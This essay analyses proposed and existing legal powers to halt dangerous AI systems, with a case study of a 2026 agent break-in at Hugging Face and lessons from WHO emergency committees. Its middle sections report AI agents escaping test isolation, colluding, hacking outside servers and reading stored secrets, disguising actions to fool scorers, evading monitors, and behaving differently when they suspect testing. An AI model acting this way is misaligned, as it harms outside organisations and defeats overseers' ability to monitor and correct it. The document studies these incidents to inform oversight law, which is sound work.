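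Regulators can also halt an AI system through ordinary enforcement. China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI let them order a provider to suspend its service if it refuses to correct a violation or if the violation is serious. The rules apply to services offered to the public in China, and their content requirements concern politics as much as safety.

Together, these laws would let Chinese officials halt a domestic AI service quickly, probably with less argument from the company than an American agency would face. They do not define when an AI model counts as the cause of an emergency. Their severity grades work better for a flood or a factory explosion, where officials can count the dead and measure the damage, than for a model that has escaped its test environment but so far hurt nobody.

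### What the White House has arranged by agreement

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, in which he asked developers to share advanced models with the government for security testing up to 30 days before release. MeriTalk describes this voluntary framework as the main federal approach to overseeing frontier AI. The order gave agencies until 1 August to set a benchmark for which models it covers. The White House later said the agencies had met the deadline but did not disclose what the benchmark contained or who had reviewed it, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026).

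On 29 September, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a further set of voluntary commitments. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

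Testing before release and outside audits could give the government earlier warning of a dangerous model. But a voluntary arrangement is least useful when a company disagrees about the danger, and the government may then turn to other powers. In June, the administration was using export controls to get what it wanted within two weeks of setting up a cooperative testing scheme with no power to compel companies.

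Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, S. 5061, would make review before release compulsory. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, it would replace voluntary access with a National Security Agency review backed by penalties. That review would not settle who could act if the danger appeared once the model was in use.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026. It would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order.

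The text on file at the U.S. House of Representatives allows an order only after the Secretary determines that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- someone or something has sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- the system has done something its developer or operator did not intend, killing at least ten people or causing at least $100 million in economic damage
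- the system has concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- the system has pursued an unintended goal, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from Rep. Ted Lieu, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill's text is narrower in one respect, because the Secretary would have to wait for an incident even if tests showed that a model could guide an amateur through making a pathogen. It is broader in another, because a model that hid one trivial action from a monitoring tool would qualify at once, even if nobody was harmed.

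The bill also excludes incidents inside structured testing and covers only technology that a company offers to third parties. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. The government could argue that the break-in itself happened outside the test. The third-party requirement is harder to overcome, so the bill might well not cover the incident that made it famous.

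Once there is a covered incident, the Secretary can order action proportionate to its nature and immediacy, from suspending particular accounts to shutting the system down. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell users, as far as practicable, how the order affects them, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance, by inspection if necessary, and reports the order to Congress. A company that defies an order could face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

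A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force during that review. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the petition fails. The company can also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The bill sets no end date for an order and no standard for lifting one, so a company that fixed the problem after missing those deadlines would have no guaranteed way to get a new decision. By contrast, the 1970 railway statute generally lets an order lapse if its review takes too long.

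The reporting deadline is also strangely long for an emergency law. A company would have up to 15 days after learning of a covered incident to report it to the department, even if the incident were a system resisting shutdown.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on the same day. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a June discussion draft that would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call.

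The FRONTIER Act would give the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce. According to a section-by-section summary from Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the Secretary could suspend or restrict a model after making a written finding that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt yet. The Secretary could also issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, which would help in the first days of an emergency, when evidence is limited.

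An order could cover a model's development and its use inside the company as well as its release. Covering internal use matters because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them, and a model might try to escape its developer's control during that time. Neither the Kill Switch Act nor the EU AI Act clearly covers that period.

According to PolicyRisk, a bill-tracking service, a provisional order would expire after about 45 days and a final order generally after 90, though the Secretary could renew a final order. The attorney general could enforce an order in the federal district court in Washington, and courts would have to handle cases quickly. Violators would face penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who wilfully defied an order could be imprisoned for up to ten years.

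The dispute over the bill has mostly been about its limits on states. As introduced, it would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers in areas such as third-party audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a revised outline that would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, but Broadband Breakfast reported a week later that no new bill text had followed.

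### Anthropic's draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill by Anthropic, which confirmed that it was circulating the text in Congress. To suspend an AI model under the draft, the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and prove its case (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). A judge in Washington, D.C., would decide (The News International, 2026, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*).

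Under Anthropic's proposal, the risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. It would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. These thresholds are much higher than the Kill Switch Act's ten deaths or $100 million, but they apply to harm that officials expect, whereas the Kill Switch Act's apply to harm that has already happened. Officials could therefore stop a model that was about to help with a biological attack only under Anthropic's proposal, and one that had killed twelve people in an unforeseen way only under the Kill Switch Act.

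Much of the evidence would come from independent evaluators registered with Commerce. Developers could pay them, provided the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) notes that this period starts when the evaluator completes the assessment, not when the danger first appears. Commerce would then need time to prepare its petition. Federal judges can grant temporary orders within hours, so the court need not be the slowest step.

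The draft would also bar every other federal agency and official from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use. This looks like a response to what happened in June, but the June letter came from Commerce itself, and it is unclear whether the draft would stop the department from using export controls again. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*, a bipartisan Senate deal was put on hold because of disagreements with Anthropic, which objected to giving Commerce an ongoing injunction power.

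Safety advocates criticized the draft. Shakeel Hashim argued in the newsletter Transformer that it would make blocking a dangerous model much harder than under the FRONTIER Act, and that it set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Within days, Anthropic told lawmakers that the bill's wording on overriding state laws had not been precise enough and that the company would rewrite that part.

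### California's proposal

California may try to act before Congress does. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a 2024 bill that included a "kill switch" requirement, but he revived the idea in a September 2026 executive order (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). The order asked for advice on requiring developers to build a switch and having an outside body verify that it worked. The resulting November report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, went further and recommended that the state be able to order the switch's use.

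California could demand an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Johnson's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that the power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong. That makes it a last resort, probably a rarely used one, since few companies would openly refuse. The difficult case is a company that says the problem is under control when officials doubt it.

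The proposal does not name the official who would give the order. California has several candidates, including the governor, the Office of Emergency Services and the Government Operations Agency, which wrote the report. Developers need to know in advance whose order they must obey, and staff need to know whom to call to report a danger. The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so others will choose the official.

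### The powers side by side

| Power | Declarer | Trigger | Order first or court first | Duration | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | | | | | |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | National market surveillance authority | System poses a risk and breaks the Act, and operator fails to correct it | Order first | No fixed end; others have three months to object | National courts; Commission can overrule |
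| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Measure is necessary and appropriate | Order first | No fixed end | EU courts |
| California driverless permits | Department of Motor Vehicles | Unreasonable risk to public safety | Order first | No fixed end | Hearing, then state courts |
| Export control letter, June 2026 | Secretary of Commerce | Technology is essential to national security | Order first | Until withdrawn | Very limited |
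| **Proposed** | | | | | |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Order first | Blank | Petition within 48 hours; appeals court within 60 days |
| FRONTIER Act | Secretary of Commerce | Imminent catastrophic risk | Order first | About 45 days provisional; 90 days final, renewable | Federal court, on a fast timetable |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from three listed causes | Court first | Not reported | Presumably the ordinary federal appeal |
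| California report | State, official not named | Emergency in which a company will not contain its system | Order first | Not in the governor's summary | Not in the governor's summary |

Senator Bernie Sanders has instead proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence. The ban would apply to every developer at all times, without requiring a finding that a particular system was hazardous, but someone would still have to decide whether a given model counted as superintelligence.

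None of the federal bills is close to becoming law. The Kill Switch Act was in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* entry lists that bill as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November, wants his bill passed before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors must reintroduce it in a House that Democrats will control.

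## What evidence should be enough

A trigger for declaring an emergency has four parts, though drafters rarely write all of them down. Severity is how bad the harm must be, probability is how likely it must be, and imminence is how soon it must be expected. The standard of proof is how sure the declarer must be about the other three.

The probability of harm is different from the standard of proof, though the two are easily confused. Several laboratories might measure the same flaw and agree that it carries a 5% chance of disaster. The evidence for that estimate would be much stronger than an anonymous tip that disaster is almost certain. A statute that says only that harm must be "likely" gives an official little guidance on how probable the harm must be or how strong the evidence must be.

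The American proposals differ mostly in what they leave out. California's would require a "credible reason" to believe that a threat is imminent, which is a low standard of proof, and it gives no figure for severity. Anthropic's draft specifies severity (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) and requires the risk to be foreseeable and imminent. But "foreseeable" implies almost nothing about probability, since even a once-in-a-century flood is foreseeable.

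The AI Kill Switch Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to find that an incident has already occurred, rather than that one is likely, before issuing an emergency order. Another subsection covers the shutdown equipment companies must have. There, one option for the Secretary to consider is graduated measures for use when there is "evidence of a credible risk" of an incident. Moving that phrase into the subsection on emergency orders would let the Secretary act before anyone was hurt.

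A past incident is useful mainly as evidence of how likely another one is. An emergency order would achieve little if the developer has already repaired the fault, even if that fault killed ten people, but a near miss may justify an order if the fault is still there.

The standard of proof matters most under Anthropic's draft, because the Commerce Department would have to prove its case to a judge. Judges in civil cases usually require a claim to be more likely true than not. One good test result might meet that standard if Commerce must show that a serious risk probably exists, but a 40% chance of mass death would not meet it if Commerce must show that the disaster itself will probably happen.

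### When a halt is worth its cost

Simple arithmetic shows how the parts of a trigger are related. Let p be the probability that a model left running causes a particular harm, L the size of that harm, r the share of it that a halt would prevent, and C the loss that halting would cause.

If the official does nothing, the expected loss is p × L. If the official halts the model, society pays C for certain and still faces the part of the harm that the halt cannot prevent, so the expected loss is C + p × (1 − r) × L. Halting is the cheaper choice when:

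p × L × r > C

A halt is justified once the probability of harm passes C / (L × r), where C is the cost of the halt, L is the loss if the harm occurs, and r is the share of that loss the halt would prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that halting a model costs $0.3 billion and prevents half the loss. If the loss would be $20 billion, the official should act once the probability passes 3%. If it would be $1 billion, the threshold rises to 60%.

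A fixed threshold such as "likely" will therefore be too strict for the largest harms or too loose for the smaller ones. A better trigger would lower the required probability as the harm grows, and require the declarer to estimate all four quantities in writing.

The share of the harm that a halt would prevent is the easiest of the four to overlook. If copies of an open-weight model are already circulating, an order might prevent only 5% of the harm. The probability needed to justify a halt then rises from 3% to 30% for the $20 billion harm, and no probability could justify one for the $1 billion harm. The June dispute over Fable 5 was partly about this share. Anthropic said other public models could find the same flaws, and if so, halting Fable alone prevented very little.

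The probability of harm needed to justify a full shutdown also depends on whether a milder order is available. Suppose that disabling one capability costs $0.03 billion and prevents 40% of the $20 billion harm. That is worth doing if the probability of harm is above about 0.4%. A full shutdown costs an extra $0.27 billion and prevents an extra 10% of the harm, or $2 billion, so it is better than the milder order only if the probability is above 13.5%. An official who considers only a shutdown will therefore order shutdowns too often.

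The formula leaves out time. An official can often wait a day for better evidence, or halt a model for two days and then reassess. Waiting makes sense if the harm is unlikely to occur in the meantime, and the main purpose of including imminence in a trigger is to test whether there is time to wait.

The formula also measures lives and money in the same units. The bills already do this implicitly. The Kill Switch Act treats ten deaths like $100 million in damage, or $10 million a death, and Anthropic's draft implies about $20 million a death. That is tolerable for ordinary accidents but not for human extinction, because if the loss L is large enough, any probability p will satisfy the formula, even a made-up one. So the rule should also require some minimum evidence, and the most sensible minimum is probably a concrete observation about the particular model, such as a test result or an incident.

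Another omission is the effect of a halt on later evidence. Developers supply most of the facts behind p, and a developer that reports a problem and then loses its product for three weeks may report less next time. The developer and its customers also bear most of C, while the public bears most of L, so the developer's own estimate will tend to favor leaving the model on.

### Tests on models that suspect a test

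Before a model has hurt anyone, an estimate of p rests mostly on tests, and these are getting harder to interpret. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release, reports in its 2 December post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the research behind that post, adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

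One problem is that models often suspect they are being tested. In a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a task, that evaluators were reading that text.

Anthropic has a stricter measure, which uses readings from inside the model and counts a transcript only if the model's belief that it is being tested seems to shape a concrete choice, not if the model merely considers the possibility. Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how much the belief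 changes behavior, or in which direction.

Whether a model should keep running can depend on that missing estimate. Suppose officials initially put the chance that a model will cause the $20 billion harm at 10%. They run a test that a safe model always passes and that catches a dangerous one 90% of the time. If the model passes, the chance of harm falls to about 1%, below the 3% threshold. Now suppose dangerous models behave well when they suspect they are being tested, so the test catches only 30% of them. A pass then lowers the chance only to about 7%, and the model should be halted. Officials can't tell which case applies without knowing how much suspicion changes a model's behavior.

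Bad behavior in a test is stronger evidence than good behavior, even if the model seems to have thought nothing was real. UK AISI learned this from an accident in late July 2026, when it was running hacking exercises with internet access switched on. It found that agents went beyond the limits of the exercise in 10 of 122 runs, and that Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 separate actions that did so. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs affected real people and organizations.

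Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise and found that the model's grounds for believing this were invalid. It frequently attacked even in settings where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies and recommend treating such behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a developer contests a declaration by arguing that its model knew it was only a test, officials should give that argument little weight.

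Tests of ability are more reliable than tests of behavior, at least when the result is alarming, because a model that can hide a skill still cannot fake a working cyberattack. But a model can cheat to raise its score. UK AISI reports that in one test, which a setup error had made impossible to solve, the model ran code on an outside service to try to access the institute's evaluation systems. Officials should therefore examine what a model produced before relying on its score.

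### The break-in at Hugging Face, day by day

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, is the best case for trying out these triggers because it has a detailed record. OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of two models, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. Many of the tasks were impossible, and agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own, looked for ways to cheat.

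About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also got into OpenAI's systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

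METR's report covers 26 June to 13 July, a period OpenAI chose, and excludes OpenAI's response. Most of the evidence about what staff knew each day therefore comes from a technical report by OpenAI. The company has an interest in how the events are portrayed, although several of the dates it gives reflect badly on it.

| Date | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training runs reach the internet without permission | An OpenAI team sees some of this |
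| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in the research network | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and advise that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | Responders find that agents have taken administrator control of an internal software service, and take it offline | OpenAI's responders; leaders miss the significance of the agents' messages |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes the tests after closing the known gaps | OpenAI |
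| 8–13 July | Agents find a new way out, and break into Hugging Face from 11 July | Hugging Face, which cuts them off on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | The public, but not whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flags agents inside OpenAI's own infrastructure | OpenAI, which sees no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials and find a match | Both companies |
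| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the incident | Everyone |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives | OpenAI |

For a week after the break-in, Hugging Face knew about the harm but not the cause. OpenAI had a record of the cause and knew about the harm by 17 July, when it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. It did not connect the two until 20 July, and then almost by accident. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already canceled them because the attacker had used them.

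### What officials could have learned, and when

Officials normally learn about an incident from the company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) presents California's SB 53 as designed to generate this kind of evidence by having companies disclose what they know and giving government bodies the means to check it. American laws and bills set reporting deadlines of 24 hours, 72 hours or 15 days. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and its voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

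The length of the deadline mattered less in July than the day on which it would have started:

| Event that starts the deadline | 24 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June: staff trace the alert to a test | 28 June | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: responders find the compromise | 6 July | 8 July | 20 July |
| 20 July: the companies find the match | 21 July | 23 July | 4 August |

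A 72-hour deadline starting on 27 June would have produced a report eleven days before the break-in. If the deadline had started on 20 July, the report would have contained nothing that OpenAI had not already published. But it is unclear whether any of these laws would have required a report of the June alert, since nobody was hurt and staff believed they were looking at a test. A short list of events that developers must always report would fix this. Governments have a similar duty to report even a single case of smallpox. The list should include agents taking administrator control of their developer's systems, whether or not a test is running.

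Whistleblowers could have filled the gap, but only if they recognized the danger. Someone at OpenAI had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in May, and SB 53 protects some safety staff who report catastrophic dangers. But OpenAI says that in early July the significance of the messages was not apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The people who saw the early signs may have thought they were only a nuisance.

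Internal logs were the best evidence, but only after the fact. Rein (2026) points out in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* that recent incidents left plenty of traces in logs and in the models' written reasoning, because current systems are still fairly bad at hiding what they do. But Rein argues that investigators should treat these records as untrusted, since a capable agent may be able to alter them. METR found signs of this in July. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained actions that the agents had disguised. The disguises it found were all small, obvious experiments meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people, but METR could not rule out having missed subtler ones.

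Logs may provide less evidence in a future incident. AISI had models try to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched only their actions. 凤凰网科技 reports that in the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of its runs, so if the refusals were spread evenly across environments, about one run in six in the weakest environment ended in an unnoticed escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated steps, and AISI still considers monitoring useful.

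Models' written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of how they reach their answers. Without writing out any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved math problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best among tested models was about six minutes. An official who asks for a model's reasoning after an incident may therefore find less of it written down.

Outside investigators can check a company's account, but slowly. METR and OpenAI agreed on terms on 29 July, and two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They published their findings on 26 August, more than six weeks after the break-in. The three relied heavily on AI agents to analyze the material because there was too much for them to read. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, and METR says it cannot rule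 out that they misled it.

The investigators also needed OpenAI's consent throughout, and OpenAI could redact non-public information. METR stands by its findings but acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced some of its drafting and redaction decisions. According to The Decoder's report on METR's proposals, a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Only the narrower kind is quick enough for an emergency declaration. The Kill Switch Act would at least remove the need for consent by letting the Secretary subpoena documents and testimony.

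### Which triggers the facts would have met

Under the Kill Switch Act, whether the May and July events count as loss-of-control incidents depends on the exclusion for "red-teaming or other structured testing". The unauthorized internet access in May happened during training, which is arguably not testing, so a loss-of-control incident in the bill's broad sense may have occurred more than six weeks before the break-in. The July agents were in a test, but the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and from 8 July the environment was no longer controlled. OpenAI could reply that it was still "other structured testing", which the bill does not define.

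The bill's third-party requirement would probably have exempted the research model from a halt order, though METR estimates that this model was behind about 95% of the agents. The remaining 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI offers to the public. Read literally, the bill might have let the Secretary halt Sol but not the model that did most of the damage. Halting Sol would have seriously disrupted customers and prevented very little damage, so the order would fail the formula even if the statute allowed it.

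Anthropic's trigger was probably not met on any day. The known damage was far below $1 billion and no injuries were reported, so Commerce would have had to predict something much worse. On 21 July it could have cited the agents' break-in at another company and their control of systems inside their own developer. But a judge would have asked what harm was likely to come next, and there was no good answer yet. METR's finding that the agents were trying to get a better test score came five weeks later, and it helps explain their behavior more than it shows how much harm they could do in pursuing that score.

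The FRONTIER Act comes closer, because it covers internal use and allows provisional orders. The Secretary of Commerce could plausibly have found an imminent catastrophic risk on 21 July. OpenAI had stopped the hacking tests by then, but related models ran until 23 July. OpenAI did not stop all training and use of the main research model until 25 July. An order would have brought the shutdown forward by a few days at most.

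California's proposed power would not have applied, because OpenAI did not refuse to contain its system once it understood what was happening. The serious mistake came earlier, between 27 June and 4 July, when staff thought the problem was manageable and let the run continue. Officials might have disagreed if they had known about the problem, but nobody outside the company did, so changing the wording of the trigger would not have helped.

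The formula, by contrast, supports a halt well before the break-in. If pausing an internal test for a week costs $2 million and prevents 90% of a possible $50 million loss, the pause is worthwhile once the probability of that loss passes about 4%. On 5 July, responders knew that agents had taken control of an internal service, and they could easily have defended an estimate above 4%. OpenAI did pause for about two days and closed the gaps it knew of, so its staff may have thought the probability had dropped. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

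The threshold is low here because halting the research model would have inconvenienced only a few OpenAI staff. No hospital or bank was using it. A law could reasonably set a much lower threshold for models that only their developer is running than for models in public use, because pausing them for a few days disrupts little and officials know the least about them.

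## Expert committees and how much their advice should bind

Few cabinet secretaries can tell from an early report whether AI agents' takeover of a developer's internal software is a nuisance or the start of something much worse, so they will ask specialists. WHO has long taken expert advice under this kind of pressure, and critics have complained about its Emergency Committees since the first one met in 2009.

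### The secret committee of 2009

That first committee dealt with H1N1, a new strain of influenza, and WHO disclosed only the name of its chair, John MacKenzie. On 11 June 2009 the Director-General, Margaret Chan, consulted the committee and announced that H1N1 had become a pandemic. The announcement activated vaccine contracts worth a lot of money, which governments had signed to take effect only if WHO declared a pandemic. The virus killed far fewer people than WHO had feared, and a year later governments were trying to get out of those contracts.

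In *WHO and the pandemic flu “conspiracies”*, a joint investigation for the medical journal BMJ and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, Cohen and Carter (2010) asked why the committee members' names were still secret. WHO told them it wanted to protect members from outside influence. That explanation was hard to accept because WHO published the names of the members of its standing committee on vaccines, along with summaries of their interests. David Salisbury, who chaired the vaccine committee, said journalists had abused its members over advice they never gave.

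Cohen and Carter's best evidence of a conflict of interest concerned WHO guidance from 2004, which told governments that they would need to stockpile antiviral drugs in advance to have them for a pandemic. Fred Hayden wrote that guidance while Roche, which makes the antiviral Tamiflu, was paying him for lectures and consulting, and WHO published it without mentioning the payments. Cohen and Carter could confirm the identities of only three Emergency Committee members besides MacKenzie. One of them, Arnold Monto, had received $3,000 in speaker's fees from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline during 2009. Cohen and Carter did not show that any payment had changed the committee's advice.

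MacKenzie told a WHO review that nobody from the industry had approached him and that secrecy was partly meant to prevent conflicts of interest, according to IP-Watch's *Committee examines undue influence coordination in WHO avian flu response* (2010). Some critics were also careless. Paul Flynn, a British politician who wrote a hostile report for the Council of Europe, spoke of a pandemic "that never really was", according to Scientific American's *Flu experts rebut conflict claims*.

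WHO did not name the members of its H1N1 committee until August 2010, after dissolving it. KFF, an American health policy organization, relayed a count of 15 members. One had been a paid consultant for five vaccine manufacturers, and three worked at public agencies that had received research money from drug companies or their associations. Sukkar (2010), in *WHO reveals H1N1 committee's links with big pharma*, counted 16 members, five with past or present industry ties. WHO judged none of these interests serious enough to exclude anyone.

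The review, led by Harvey Fineberg, president of the US Institute of Medicine, sent its final report, *Implementation of the International Health Regulations (2005)* (WHO, 2011), to WHO's member states in May 2011. The reviewers found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced WHO's decisions or tried to, but they found that WHO had failed to manage possible conflicts of interest (Zarocostas, 2011, *WHO processes on dealing with a pandemic need to be overhauled*). CIDRAP's *Pandemic review committee defends WHO response* reports that they understood the wish to shield committee members from pressure but thought the secrecy had fed suspicion. Skeptics could doubt the reviewers too, because by Cohen and Carter's count, 13 of the 29 belonged to the roster from which WHO fills its Emergency Committees, and one was MacKenzie himself.

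The charge that industry bought a pandemic declaration remains unproven, but the damage from hiding advisers' names is well documented. An AI law can easily avoid that damage by requiring the government to publish its advisers' names and interests when it appoints them. The government will also have to check for ties to both the developer and its competitors. An adviser with ties to the developer may resist a halt, while one with ties to a competitor may welcome it because the competitor stands to gain the developer's customers.

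### What question the committee was answering

Mullen, Potter and colleagues (2020) read all 66 committee statements on nine outbreaks between 2009 and early 2020 for *An analysis of International Health Regulations Emergency Committees and Public Health Emergency*. They recorded which of the three criteria for a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) each committee had cited: an extraordinary event, a risk of international spread and a possible need for coordination.

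The committees' recommendations are hard to reconcile. In February 2016 a committee recommended declaring an emergency over Zika without mentioning international spread or the need for coordination. Later that year, another committee recommended against declaring one for yellow fever, although it had found a risk of international spread and a need for more international support. Committees cited gaps in knowledge as a reason to call H1N1 and Zika extraordinary, but never called MERS extraordinary, even though a newly discovered coronavirus caused it. In June 2019 the committee on Ebola in Congo called the outbreak extraordinary, acknowledged that it had reached Uganda and asked other countries for more money, but still concluded that the outbreak did not meet all three criteria.

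The likely cause is that the committees were considering whether a declaration would be useful. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?*, which extends the analysis to 101 statements, contains examples of this. In one of the early Ebola meetings, the committee declined to recommend a declaration because it doubted that formal recommendations would improve the response. A month after the June meeting it supported one, mainly because the disease had reached a city of two million people but also because the world was not paying enough attention. The COVID-19 committee later wanted to keep the emergency in force partly to hold governments' attention. Usefulness is a sensible thing to consider, but an outbreak can meet the definition even if declaring an emergency would do no good.

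Both studies relied on published statements, which may omit careful reasoning from the meetings. The first statement, in 2009, was 217 words long. Statements since the start of COVID-19 have averaged about 3,000 words, roughly three times the earlier average. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to work through all three criteria explicitly, but it left them out when it recommended ending the emergency ten months later.

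Mullen and colleagues want every committee to state whether the event meets each criterion, and on what evidence. They also want committees to include experts in global health law, which no committee had done. A year earlier in the same journal, Mark Eccleston-Turner and Adam Kamradt-Scott had called for more transparent committee decisions.

An AI panel could avoid much of this confusion if the law required it to give estimates before opinions. Specialists are well placed to estimate how likely a model is to cause a given harm, how large that harm would be and how much of it a halt would prevent. They have no special insight into how much a shutdown would harm hospitals and banks, and someone accountable to the public should decide how much risk the public bears. If the panel gives its estimates separately from its opinions, everyone can see whether a later dispute is about the danger or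 about the harm a shutdown would do.

### Nine to six

In June 2022 the mpox committee advised against declaring an emergency, with eleven members against and three in favor. Reported cases then rose from about 3,000 to more than 16,000 in a month. The committee met again on 21 July and split nine to six against. Two days later Tedros declared an emergency.

WHO denied that Tedros had overruled the committee. Mike Ryan, the head of its emergencies program, said at the press conference that the committee had reached no consensus, so Tedros was not going against it (WHO, 2022). Tedros described himself as a "tie-breaker". *Science* had reported that he "rejected" the committee's advice, but changed its headline after WHO argued that there had been no advice to reject, according to a note on Kupferschmidt's article, *WHO chief declares monkeypox an international emergency*. The later study of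 101 statements still counts this as the first time a Director-General overruled a committee.

The nine-to-six vote was a clear majority rather than a tie. But WHO's account implies that a committee has given advice only if it reaches consensus, so even a clear majority can be treated as no advice. Tedros had good grounds for declaring an emergency, but he could have defended the decision without that argument, because the law gave him alone the authority to make it.

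WHO (2022) published both sides' reasons in its report of the meeting. Members in favor said that the outbreak met all three criteria and that official counts probably understated it. Those against said that the disease was mostly mild, that twelve countries had most of the cases, and that cases showed early signs of decline in some of those countries. They also feared that a declaration would stigmatize gay and bisexual men and create unnecessary demand for vaccines. Clare Wenham, a global health researcher, told Science that the outbreak had clearly met the legal criteria and that governments need to trust that the process is the same each time.

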